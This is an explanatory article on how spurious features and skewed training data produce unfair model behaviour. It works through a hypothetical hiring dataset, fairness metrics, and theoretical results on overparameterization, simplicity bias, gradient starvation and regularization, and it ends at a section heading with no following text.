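# Spurious features and unbalanced training data as sources of unfair model behaviour

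## How skewed data can produce unequal treatment

A spurious feature is a part of a model's input that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not relevant to the task, so the correlation can fail elsewhere. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, repeat the standard example. Photographs of cows mostly show pasture and photographs of camels mostly show desert, so an image classifier can score well by using the colour of the ground, but it then labels a cow on yellow sand as a camel. When the feature is a person's sex, race or age, or something correlated with one of these, such errors harm people who don't fit the usual pattern. Unbalanced data can also lead to unfair treatment without a misleading feature, because a model trained on very few members of a group may judge that group badly. Both problems can go unnoticed when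 the model's average score is high.

### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". Programmers collect training examples, each of which pairs a case's features with its correct label, and a learning algorithm searches for a function whose outputs match those labels. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average error over all the examples. Every example counts equally, so a few unusual cases have little effect on the result.

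A hypothetical firm wants to automate the first decision it makes on each job applicant. Its archive holds 1,000 past applications, each recording the applicant's sex, their work-sample test result and the outcome.

| | Hired | Rejected | Total | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 360 | 240 | 600 | 60% |
| Women | 40 | 360 | 400 | 10% |

Here the label is the outcome, with "hired" as the positive label, and sex is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic on which we judge unequal treatment. Examples with the same label and the same value of the attribute form a cell, so the archive has four cells. (Papers on spurious correlations often call a cell a "group", which is confusing when they also call women a group.) Most men were hired and most women were not. The minority cells, where that correlation does not hold, are hired women (4% of the archive) and rejected men (24%).

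The base-rate gap is the difference between two groups in the share of examples with the positive label, here 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an evaluation of the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, calls this quantity "base rate parity", although a larger value means less parity.

Now suppose sex were the algorithm's only feature. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, states that the most accurate rule for any set of features is to predict the positive label whenever its probability, given those features, exceeds one half. In the archive, a man has a 0.6 chance of being hired and a woman a 0.1 chance, so the most accurate rule is to hire every man and no woman. This rule matches 720 of the 1,000 records, those of 360 hired men and 360 rejected women, but is wrong about every hired woman and every rejected man. Its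 accuracy is 72%, compared with the 60% the firm would get by rejecting everyone.

Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the cell where the model does worst, is therefore 0%. Splitting accuracy by sex alone would not have revealed this. The rule is right about 60% of the men and 90% of the women, so a manager who checked only those two figures might conclude that it served women better, even though it rejected every woman.

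The smaller a cell is, the less its errors affect average accuracy. A rule that got every record right except those of the 40 hired women would be 96% accurate. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same book, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that a "5% error" figure can hide terrible performance on a minority group. Real datasets can be more lopsided than the invented one. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a chest X-ray collection to compare training methods, and the smallest cell in that collection holds 574 of 338,134 training images. A model could get every image in a cell of that share wrong and lose less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

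### What makes a feature spurious

A core feature is relevant to the task and predicts the label in every group. In the archive, the work-sample test is meant to be a core feature because it measures whether someone can do the job. Sex is a spurious feature because it does not measure this. A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature instead of the core feature, such as "hire every man and no woman", is called a shortcut.

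The judgement that a hiring tool should not use sex did not come from the table. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, starts from a statistical definition that looks more objective: two variables have a spurious correlation when they go together by coincidence or because a third variable affects both. But this definition can include useful correlations and exclude unfair ones. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The moon affects both and neither affects the other, so the correlation is spurious by this definition, yet it is stable and a forecaster could use it to predict tides fairly well. If managers in the hiring archive turned women down for being women, then sex did cause the outcome and the correlation would not count as spurious, but hardly anyone would accept that as a reason to let a hiring tool use sex.

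Machine-learning researchers mostly do not use the causal definition. Bell and Wang classified 287 papers by their reasons for calling correlations spurious, and a paper could fall into several categories. Only 12 papers (4%) gave a causal reason. The most common reason was that the correlation would not hold in new data (126 papers, 44%), followed by irrelevance to the task (104), harm (80) and the fact that a human would not use it (53). The definition at the start of this section combines relevance and generalisation, and judging either requires information from outside the dataset. Relevance depends on the task. Anyone who claims that a correlation "does not generalise" has to name the setting in which it fails because, as Bell and Wang point out, every correlation fails in some conceivable setting.

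Once somebody has fixed the task and the place of use, whether a correlation holds there is a factual question that new data can answer, so their conclusion that spuriousness is in the eye of the beholder goes a little too far. But the training data cannot determine the task. The same 1,000 records could come from prejudiced managers, from a year in which far more of the men had experience in the trade, or from a clerk who lost a box of women's files. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan illustrate this with two patterns a learning algorithm might find, that smoking is associated with cancer and that girls like pink. People count the first as knowledge and the second as a stereotype, but the algorithm has no general way to tell them apart.

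This judgement is even harder in medicine, because sex or age can be a real cause of disease. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) says that a model may use a sensitive attribute as a shortcut even when a known biological mechanism links that attribute to the diagnosis.

### Four faults in the data

People often use "biased data" to describe faults that work differently and need different repairs. Three of these faults show up in the counts. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) describes a dataset by the share of positive labels and by how often the attribute lines up with the label among positive examples and among negative ones. For the archive, these numbers are 0.4 (400 of 1,000 applicants were hired), 0.9 (360 of the 400 hired were men) and 0.6 (360 of the 600 rejected were women). Together with the total,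 they determine how many men and women were hired and rejected, and varying them lets us tell the faults apart.

One fault is having too few examples of a group. Suppose the archive holds 950 men and 50 women, and 40% of each were hired. Sex doesn't predict hiring, but a model that was right about every man and wrong about every woman would still be 95% accurate. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) calls this attribute imbalance and notes that the scarce attribute need not be a reliable predictor of the label. Scarcity hurts when the groups differ in how features relate to the label. If the test predicted success in the same way for both sexes, what the model learned from men would work just as well for women. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a filter for fake account names. In a culture where most people share a small stock of names,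 an unusual name is a reason for suspicion, while in a culture where unique names are normal, a popular name is more likely to be fake. A filter that learns mainly from the first culture will reject real people from the second.

Correlation between the label and the attribute is a separate problem from unequal group sizes, and balancing the groups does not fix it. Suppose the firm's records covered 500 men, of whom it hired 300, and 500 women, of whom it hired 50. The base-rate gap would still be 0.5. The shortcut "hire every man and no woman" would now match 750 records, and its accuracy would rise from 72% to 75% because the added women follow the old hiring pattern.

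Yang and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to show how such a correlation enters a prediction. Write *y* for the label, *a* for the attribute and *x*<sub>core</sub> for the core features. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \times \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \times P(y)$$

The fraction containing *a* compares how common the attribute is among cases with label *y* and among all cases with the same core features. We can leave the test out for now. Men make up 90% of those hired and 60% of applicants, a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying that by the overall hiring rate of 0.4 gives a man a 0.6 chance of being hired. For women, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.4, or 0.25, which gives a chance of 0.1.

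Adding the test result back can change the picture entirely, because the comparison is then between people with the same result. If men and women with the same result had equal chances, the ratio would be 1 for both sexes, and knowing someone's sex would add nothing. A base-rate gap is therefore only a warning. Training encourages a model to use the attribute only if it still helps predict the label once the core features are accounted for, or if the model captures the core features poorly.

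A rare label can make a useless model look accurate even when men and women are hired at the same rate. If the firm had hired 12 of 600 men and 8 of 400 women, 2% of each, a model that rejected everyone would be 98% accurate but useless. *Classification* gives the example of a model that predicts that no one will have a fatal traffic accident next year. In the original archive, the label is rare only among women, so a model that rejects every woman is correct for 90% of them.

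The labels may also be wrong in a way that depends on the group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention performance reviews, which carry over the prejudices of the managers who wrote them, and arrests, which depend on where police looked as well as on who broke the law. Suppose that 200 of the firm's 360 rejected women were as well qualified as the men it hired, and that all its other decisions were sound. Then 240 of the 400 women deserved a job, or 60%, the same as the men's rate. This error does not show up in the counts, because the three numbers are still 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6, and more records from the same managers would repeat it. Finding it takes other evidence, such as a blind re-marking of the old applications.

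A dataset can have more than one fault. Yang and colleagues classified 12 datasets by type of fault and found more than one type in six of them. One of the six, a chest X-ray dataset with a very small subgroup, combined a spurious correlation, scarce attributes and a rare label.

### Measuring the disparity

Worst-group accuracy shows how badly a model can fail a cell. Two other measures compare the groups directly. The demographic parity difference is the gap between two groups in how often the model predicts the positive label:

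$$\left| P(\text{predict hire} \mid \text{man}) - P(\text{predict hire} \mid \text{woman}) \right|$$

In hiring, demographic parity requires that every group be selected at the same rate, without considering who deserved the job. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes it as a stronger version of the American "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's.

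*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equalized odds as the requirement that predictions be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome, or label. For a yes-or-no decision such as hiring, the groups must have the same true positive rate (the share of applicants who should be hired that the model accepts) and the same false positive rate (the share of applicants who should be rejected that it accepts). *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the widely used Fairlearn software library, defines the equalized odds difference as the larger of the gaps between groups in these two rates.

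"Hire every man and no woman" does as badly as possible on both. It accepts all men and no women, a demographic parity difference of 1. Its true positive rate is 1 for men and 0 for women, its false positive rate is likewise 1 and 0, and so the equalized odds difference is 1 as well. Other rules for the same archive split the measures apart:

| Rule | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
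|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire every man and no woman | 72% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Reject everyone | 60% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Reproduce the archive exactly | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hire 60% of each sex: the 360 men and 40 women in the archive, plus 200 rejected women | 80% | 44% | 0 | 0.56 |

A model that rejects everyone scores perfectly on both fairness measures, so neither measure is very informative without an accuracy figure. The conflict between the last two rows is more instructive. A model that makes no errors on the archive has a demographic parity difference of 0.5 because the base rates differ by 0.5. Hardt and colleagues criticise demographic parity because it rules out the perfect predictor whenever the outcome and the attribute are correlated. In the archive, no rule that accepts men and women at the same rate can exceed 80% accuracy.

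Equalized odds and demographic parity also conflict for imperfect models. Suppose a model satisfies equalized odds, with true positive rate *t* and false positive rate *f* for both sexes. It accepts a share 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* of the men and 0.1*t* + 0.9*f* of the women. The difference is 0.5(*t* − *f*), which is the base-rate gap times *t* − *f*. With *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, the demographic parity difference is 0.3. It is zero only if *t* equals *f*, in which case the model accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. *Classification* proves more generally that with a yes-or-no outcome and unequal base rates, no informative prediction can satisfy both criteria.

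The choice between demographic parity and equalized odds depends on whether the labels can be trusted. If the firm wrongly rejected 200 qualified women, as supposed earlier, the model that reproduces the archive accepts every qualified man but only 40 of the 240 qualified women. Its true positive rates are then 1 for men and 0.17 for women, so its real equalized odds difference is 0.83, rather than the zero in the table. The rule in the last row makes no mistakes if the 200 extra women it accepts are the ones the managers wrongly rejected. Fairlearn similarly advises that demographic parity may suit data with known biases, while equalized odds needs an outcome that measures what it should.

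Both criteria have critics even when the labels are sound. Demographic parity constrains the share of each group that a model accepts but not which people, so a firm could select men carefully and women at random and still comply. Hardt and colleagues add that this can happen without ill will when there is little training data on one group. *Classification* reports an objection to equalized odds: the most accurate predictor generally has unequal error rates when base rates differ, so equalizing them makes predictions worse for some group than they could have been. The usual reply is that the criterion raises the question of who is harmed by the model's mistakes.

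### From skewed data to a disparity

A model trained on skewed data can be unfair for other reasons. To show that the skew led to unfairness through a spurious feature, a researcher has to establish that the data are skewed in the way alleged, that the model uses the feature, and that this use causes the disparity.

Counting the training examples with each combination of attribute and label shows whether the data is skewed, provided that the attribute was recorded and the labels are accurate. It is harder to show that a model uses the attribute. Deleting the column for sex proves little, because many features that each correlate weakly with sex can together reveal it. Finding traces of sex in a model's internal workings is not enough either, since a model may encode an attribute without using it to make decisions. A direct test changes the feature, holds everything else fixed and checks whether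 the prediction changes. The firm could do this by submitting the same application twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's.

A model that passes the swap test can still accept men and women at different rates. If it used only the applicants' test results, and those results matched the archive's outcomes perfectly, it would accept 60% of men and 10% of women. A model can also fail the swap test slightly but make most of its mistakes about women because it had only 40 hired women to learn from. Removing its reliance on sex would then leave most of those mistakes in place.

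*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* tests whether a model's encoding of a sensitive attribute causes its unfairness. The method trains a family of models that encode the attribute to different degrees and checks whether fairness changes with the strength of the encoding. If the encoding is incidental, fairness should not change with it. In simulations, the strength of the encoding could vary widely with the random starting point of training, so a researcher must first confirm that the intervention meant to change it does so reliably. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), the method showed that clinical models often encode age or sex and that this does not always cause unfair predictions.

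The fairness measures cannot replace such tests. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations with different causes, which intuitively differ in fairness, can produce the same joint statistics of outcome, prediction and attribute, so any measure computed from those statistics has the same value in both. An outside auditor often has only those statistics. A researcher who can train models can run a stronger test by building two datasets that differ only in the skew, training the same kind of model on each, repeating the training enough times to rule out chance, and comparing the disparities. Any difference between the disparities is an effect of the skew, but showing whether the model learned a shortcut or had too few examples requires a test of the feature itself.

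## Theory and simulation: why training favours the spurious feature

In the hiring archive, the most accurate rule based on sex alone was a shortcut. A shortcut can also be the most accurate rule when the model has a core feature to use. Suppose that half of all examples have a positive label and that the model sees two yes-or-no features. The spurious feature matches the label in 95% of examples, the core feature matches it in 85%, and their errors are independent given the label.

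The features agree in 81.5% of examples, and any sensible rule then follows both. What matters is the other 18.5%. The spurious feature is right and the core feature wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of examples, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. In a conflict, the odds in favour of the spurious feature are therefore

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.15}{0.85} \approx 3.4$$

The most accurate rule follows the spurious feature whenever the two features conflict, so the core feature never affects the output. This rule is 95% accurate on average, with 100% accuracy where the correlation holds and 0% in the minority cells. A rule that used only the core feature would be 85% accurate in every cell, but standard training would favour the first rule because its average accuracy is ten points higher.

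Counting each minority example 19 times gives all four cells equal weight. The spurious feature then matches the label half the time, so it carries no information about the label. When the two features conflict, the odds become 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1, in favour of the core feature, and the best rule scores 85% in every cell.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020), discussed below, includes an image task close to this calculation. It uses Colored MNIST, in which a network must separate handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time. Colour matches the label with probability 0.9 in one training set and 0.8 in another. If the sets are the same size, that is 85% overall, and the odds favour colour by 1.9 to 1. Standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data but 23.7% on test images where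 colour matched the label only a tenth of the time. Colour alone could not have produced 91.1%, so the network must also have memorised some training images. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0% on the test.

The odds argument depends on the core feature being weak. If there is a second, independent core feature of the same quality, the two together outweigh the spurious feature when both contradict it (32 to 1 against 19 to 1), and the best rule's accuracy in the minority cells rises from 0% to 72%. Many researchers study a more extreme case, in which the core feature predicts the training labels perfectly and the spurious feature does not. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls this case one of the most canonical. The best rule then ignores the spurious feature, so if a network still learns a shortcut,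 the cause must lie in how it learns.

### Why weighting can fail in large models

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that giving every cell equal weight can fail to solve the first problem in overparameterized models, which have more than enough adjustable numbers to fit every training example.

Their simulated data has a label *y* and an attribute *a*, each either 1 or −1. The two are equal in the majority cells and opposite in the minority cells. Each example consists of 100 core numbers and 100 spurious numbers:

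$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1}, \sigma^2_{\text{core}} I), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1}, \sigma^2_{\text{spu}} I)$$

Every core number is the label plus random noise, and every spurious number is the attribute plus random noise. The majority fraction, *p*<sub>maj</sub>, is the share of examples in which the attribute matches the label. The spurious-core information ratio, σ²<sub>core</sub>/σ²<sub>spu</sub>, is high when the spurious numbers indicate the attribute more clearly than the core numbers indicate the label.

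The main simulation used 3,000 examples, a majority fraction of 0.9 and a ratio of 100 (variances of 100 and 1). Averaging the 100 core numbers gives the right label about 84% of the time. The spurious numbers indicate the attribute almost perfectly, so they give the right label 90% of the time. This set-up is a noisier version of the 95% and 85% example.

Sagawa and colleagues fitted a weighted logistic regression to random transformations of these inputs and made the model larger by adding transformations. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a small model that could not fit all its training data. In very large models, worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, although average error was lower. They found the same pattern on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men, when they trained weighted networks of widths 1 to 96 to recognise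 blond hair. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. As width grew, training error fell to zero and worst-group test error rose above 60%.

They argue that a large model can fit the minority cells without learning anything that applies to new members, because it can memorise each example from the noise peculiar to it. A small model cannot do this, so if it follows the spurious feature, its errors on the weighted minority greatly increase its training loss.

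A large model can reach zero training error by using the spurious feature and memorising the 300 minority examples, or by using the core feature and memorising every example for which that feature is wrong (roughly 16% of 3,000, or 480). Sagawa and colleagues hypothesise that training tends towards the solution that requires less memorisation, which here is the spurious feature. If the cells were equal in size, a model using the spurious feature would have to memorise 1,500 examples, and one using the core feature still about 480. Their simulations fit this account. With a majority fraction of 0.5, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small one. Large models also did best when the researchers replaced the spurious numbers with noise.

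Weighting the examples makes no difference in the end because weighted and unweighted logistic regression converge to the same classifier. Once the model fits every training example, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident, so its parameters keep growing. Their direction settles on the max-margin classifier, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Counting an example's error 19 times does not move that boundary.

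To prove that this model can be a shortcut, the team analysed a simpler linear case in which each example has one core number, one spurious number and *N* noise numbers. When *N* is large, the noise in different examples is nearly perpendicular, so a model can correct its answer on one example while barely affecting the others. Each correction adds to the sum of the model's squared weights. The max-margin classifier is, up to scale, the solution that fits every example with the smallest such sum. This sum needs to grow only with the number of minority examples if the model uses the spurious feature, but must grow with the total number of examples if it uses the core feature.

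The resulting theorem shows that the large model's worst-group error is at least two thirds, while a weighted model without noise numbers can stay below one quarter. However, the theorem requires the majority to make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, far more than the 90% in the simulation. It also assumes that the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that in real data the core feature may be accurate but complicated, and that training may neglect it for that reason.

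### The effect of model size

Larger models had worse worst-group error in these results because increasing model size removed the benefit of weighting. Under standard training without weights, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The results therefore do not mean that larger models are generally less fair.

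Later work on standard training mostly supports this reading. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several image and language networks and found that larger ones did no worse on the worst group. Pretrained networks sometimes improved with size, but those trained from scratch did not. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer network had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer one. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) found that extra parameters generally improved or stabilised performance on the minority in a theoretical regression model with two groups.

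The newest and largest comparison is less encouraging about size. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that classify a picture by finding the caption that fits it best. They measured how closely the ranking of models by size matched their ranking by accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none:

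| Test | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy (one spurious attribute) | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy (two spurious attributes) | 0.05 | 0.41 |

Larger models often differ in other ways too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in the size of their image network. In 26 such comparisons, the larger model gained an average of 2.6 percentage points on ImageNet but lost 0.6 on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so the average loss is only weak evidence that size does harm, though the results do suggest that it does not reliably help.

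The training data seems to matter more. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion image-caption pairs averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering. That is too strong, because the two averages cover different sets of models, but matched models also did better with filtered data. None of these models were trained on the benchmarks, so the results concern shortcuts learned from web data and do not directly test the memorising argument.

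### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce models that use simple features and ignore complicated ones. It could explain why networks learn shortcuts even when the core feature is perfectly accurate. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made this previously vague idea measurable by defining a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature.

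In the synthetic data, a "linear" feature and a "slab" feature both predict the label perfectly. The linear feature needs one cut to separate the labels, because all positive examples lie on one side and all negative examples on the other. In a slab feature, positive and negative examples alternate in blocks along a line. With three slabs, one label occupies the middle and the other occupies both ends, so a model needs two cuts.

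Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on a linear feature, a three-slab feature and pure noise, relies almost exclusively on the linear feature. Its weights on the slab feature hardly move from their random starting values. The reason lies in the first steps of gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Every example pushes the weights on the linear feature the same way, but examples at the two ends of the slab feature have the same label and push its weights in opposite directions, so they nearly cancel. By the time the network could combine its units into a slab detector, it already predicts the labels using the linear feature.

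The experiments went beyond the theorem, using images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. One class always had a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck. Shuffling the digits or the photographs between examples showed which part a trained network used. Four well-known image networks scored 100% and still did so when the photographs were shuffled, but they could no longer tell the classes apart when the digits were shuffled. The photographs were usable too, since one of the same networks reached 95.4% when classifying cars and trucks alone.

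The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less predictive. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with a linear feature that predicted 95% of labels and several seven-slab features that each predicted 100%. The networks followed the linear feature, although by the odds argument the best rule follows the slabs. They scored about 95% on new data, and their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the linear feature. Without that feature, the same networks reached 100% with the same number of examples, so neither too little data nor too little capacity explains the failure.

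These datasets are artificial, and applying the results to real shortcuts depends on a hypothesis that Shah and colleagues state openly, that spurious features in real data are simple. This is plausible for some features, such as a background colour compared with an animal's shape. It is harder to assess for sex or race in a portrait, because nobody has counted the straight pieces needed to recognise them. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier studies used partly synthetic data because they lacked a general definition of a feature. Morwani and colleagues give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

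The strength of simplicity bias can also depend on the training method. Shah and colleagues saw the bias with several optimisers, the procedures that use errors to change the weights. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared two common optimisers on a different synthetic task. Networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each change from a small batch of examples, relied heavily on the simple spurious feature. Networks trained with Adam, which also adapts the size of the change for each weight, made better use of the core feature and had higher test accuracy.

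### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network ends up using, and gradient starvation is one way learning that feature can stop the network from learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, and *Gradient Starvation* developed the idea into a more general theory.

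The mechanism comes from cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers. For each training example, the size of the gradient at the model's output equals one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At the start, a two-way classifier gives each label a probability of about 0.5, so every gradient is about 0.5. Suppose the network then learns to use colour and gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every example where colour matches the label. The gradient for each of those examples falls to 0.01, one fiftieth of what it was. The network then learns very little about shape from these examples, even though they contain information about it.

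*Gradient Starvation* defines a feature as one of the main directions in which the training data can change the network's output. Each feature *i* has a strength *s<sub>i</sub>*, and the trained network has a response *z<sub>i</sub>*\* to it. The stronger feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

which means that making feature 1 stronger reduces how much the finished network responds to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens when the strengths differ and training couples the two features. The proof covers two features, two classes and a weak coupling. It also treats the network as extremely wide, in a regime where its output is a linear function of its weights and its internal features barely change during training. Real networks do change their features.

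An experiment on Colored MNIST supports the mechanism outside that regime. A penalty designed to undo the coupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still learned colour, but its predictions from colour were less confident, and it also learned shape. The researchers tuned the penalty on the test data, so the result is better evidence that the coupling matters than of how well the penalty would work in practice. Starvation can be harmless if the dominant feature remains reliable in new data, and neglecting the weaker features may even keep the network from fitting noise.

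Minority examples complicate this account because the shortcut gets them wrong, so their push on the network stays strong. Let λ be the minority's share of the data and *q* the network's confidence in the answer that the spurious feature suggests. The majority pushes *q* up with total strength (1 − λ)(1 − *q*), and the minority pushes it down with total strength λ*q*. These balance when *q* = 1 − λ, so with a 5% minority, confidence in the shortcut should stop rising at 95%. At that point, both groups still push towards the core feature, with a combined strength of 2λ(1 − λ). This is 0.095 for a 5% minority and 0.02 for a 1% minority, down from 0.5 at the start of training.

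LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, worked out what follows for a two-layer network that does learn its own features. The correct label depends on whether two yes-or-no inputs differ (the "exclusive or", or XOR), so neither input is informative alone. A third input is the spurious feature and usually matches the label. They proved that learning goes through these stages:

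1. In a very short first stage, the weights within each unit of the network line up so that the unit responds to the spurious feature in the useful direction.
2. The response to the spurious feature then grows exponentially. The response to the core feature also grows, but from a much smaller initial push.
3. As the network becomes confident about the majority, the growth of the spurious feature slows and the core feature receives almost no further push.

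By the end, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even when there is enough data to learn the XOR rule if the spurious feature were absent. The last stage of the proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated larger, constant minority shares, the network could learn the core feature later in training, although it kept the spurious one in a separate set of units. There is no proof yet for the full network in this case, but in their simplified equations the core feature grows about three times as fast with a 5% minority as with a 1% minority.

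The theories support the claim that networks learn the spurious feature first more firmly than any claim about which feature they rely on after training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves that very wide networks learn a frequent and strong spurious feature faster early in training. Whether the core feature catches up depends on the size of the minority and the length of training. If a network memorises its minority examples, it may lose the training signal that would let the core feature catch up.

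### Regularization and the trade-off with test loss

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, found that ridge regression, a routine precaution against overfitting, can also lead a model to rely on a shortcut. Ridge regression fits a linear model with a penalty proportional to the sum of its squared weights. The penalty keeps the model from reacting too strongly to noise in the training data.

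In their set-up, the label *y* depends only on the core features plus noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features and have no other connection to the label. To measure reliance on them, Bombari and Mondelli replace an example's core features with those of an unrelated example, written $\tilde{x}_{\text{core}}$, and check whether the model's output still varies with the original label:

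$$C = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}_{\text{core}}, x_{\text{spu}}),\, y\big)$$

One way to test whether a model uses spurious features is to paste a truck over a boat on blue water. If the output still leans towards "boat", that information can only have come through the spurious features.

Without a penalty, and with more examples than input numbers, *C* is zero on average. Ordinary regression recovers the true weights apart from noise, and the true weight on the spurious features is zero. A penalty on squared weights changes this because it is smaller when the model spreads weight across features. A single weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1, while two weights of 0.5 give a total of only 0.5. If two features usually agree, sharing the weight between them barely changes the predictions.

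In a simple example of this effect, the label equals the core feature, and the core and spurious features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. With unlimited data and a penalty of strength τ, the weight on the spurious feature is 0.9τ / ((1 + τ)² − 0.81).

| Penalty τ | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
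| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Reliance first rises with the penalty, then falls because a very strong penalty shrinks every weight towards zero. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the high-dimensional case follows the same broad pattern and that, given enough data, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies where *C* is positive and still rising. A developer who tunes the penalty on test data that resembles the training data will therefore choose a model that uses the spurious features. Those features improve predictions as long as boats keep appearing on blue water, but make them worse when the core and spurious features vary independently.

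Bombari and Mondelli also define simplicity differently from Shah and colleagues, who used straight pieces. In their analysis, a spurious feature is simple if most of its variation lies along a few directions, as when the pixels of a background change together. When they processed the backgrounds in pictures of boats and trucks to spread this variation more evenly, the models relied on the backgrounds less.

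A regression on very many random transformations of the input provably behaves like ordinary ridge regression with an extra penalty, even if the developer sets the penalty to zero. Part of this extra penalty remains as the model grows. Its size depends on the type of transformation, and in simulations one type produced clear reliance on the spurious features while another produced almost none.

This is compatible with the finding by Sagawa and colleagues that a strong penalty reduced worst-group error in large weighted models. Their penalty prevented the model from fitting every training example, which allowed the weights on the minority cells to have an effect again. Bombari and Mondelli study training without such weights. Their exact results for linear regression assume normally distributed data, a linear relation between core features and label, and squared error. The extension to large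 models relaxes the first two assumptions, but the transformations stay fixed, so the model cannot learn new features as LaBonte and Muthukumar's network does.

### Unequal errors without a shortcut

Training can also widen a gap between groups when there is no spurious feature. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyses ridge regression on two groups that may differ in how their features vary and how those features relate to the outcome. It compares the gap in error between the groups when each has its own model with the gap when both share one. If the shared model's gap is larger, training has amplified a difference in difficulty between the groups.

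In Subramonian and colleagues' model, amplification occurred even when groups were equal in size and there was no spurious correlation. A suitable penalty or stopping training earlier could reduce it, but some gaps remained no matter how many parameters the model had. The theory represents a network by a linear model, and they caution that some mechanisms may differ in nonlinear networks. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reaches a compatible conclusion about neural networks: simplicity bias can harm a group whose examples are more complex for the model than another group's, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

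When the groups are unequal in size, the length of training also matters. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) showed that standard training can pass through a long phase in which the model learns little beyond the majority's traits, and derived the minimum additional training needed to get past it. A developer who stops training when average error levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned enough about the minority.

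## Benchmark experiments with a known spurious feature

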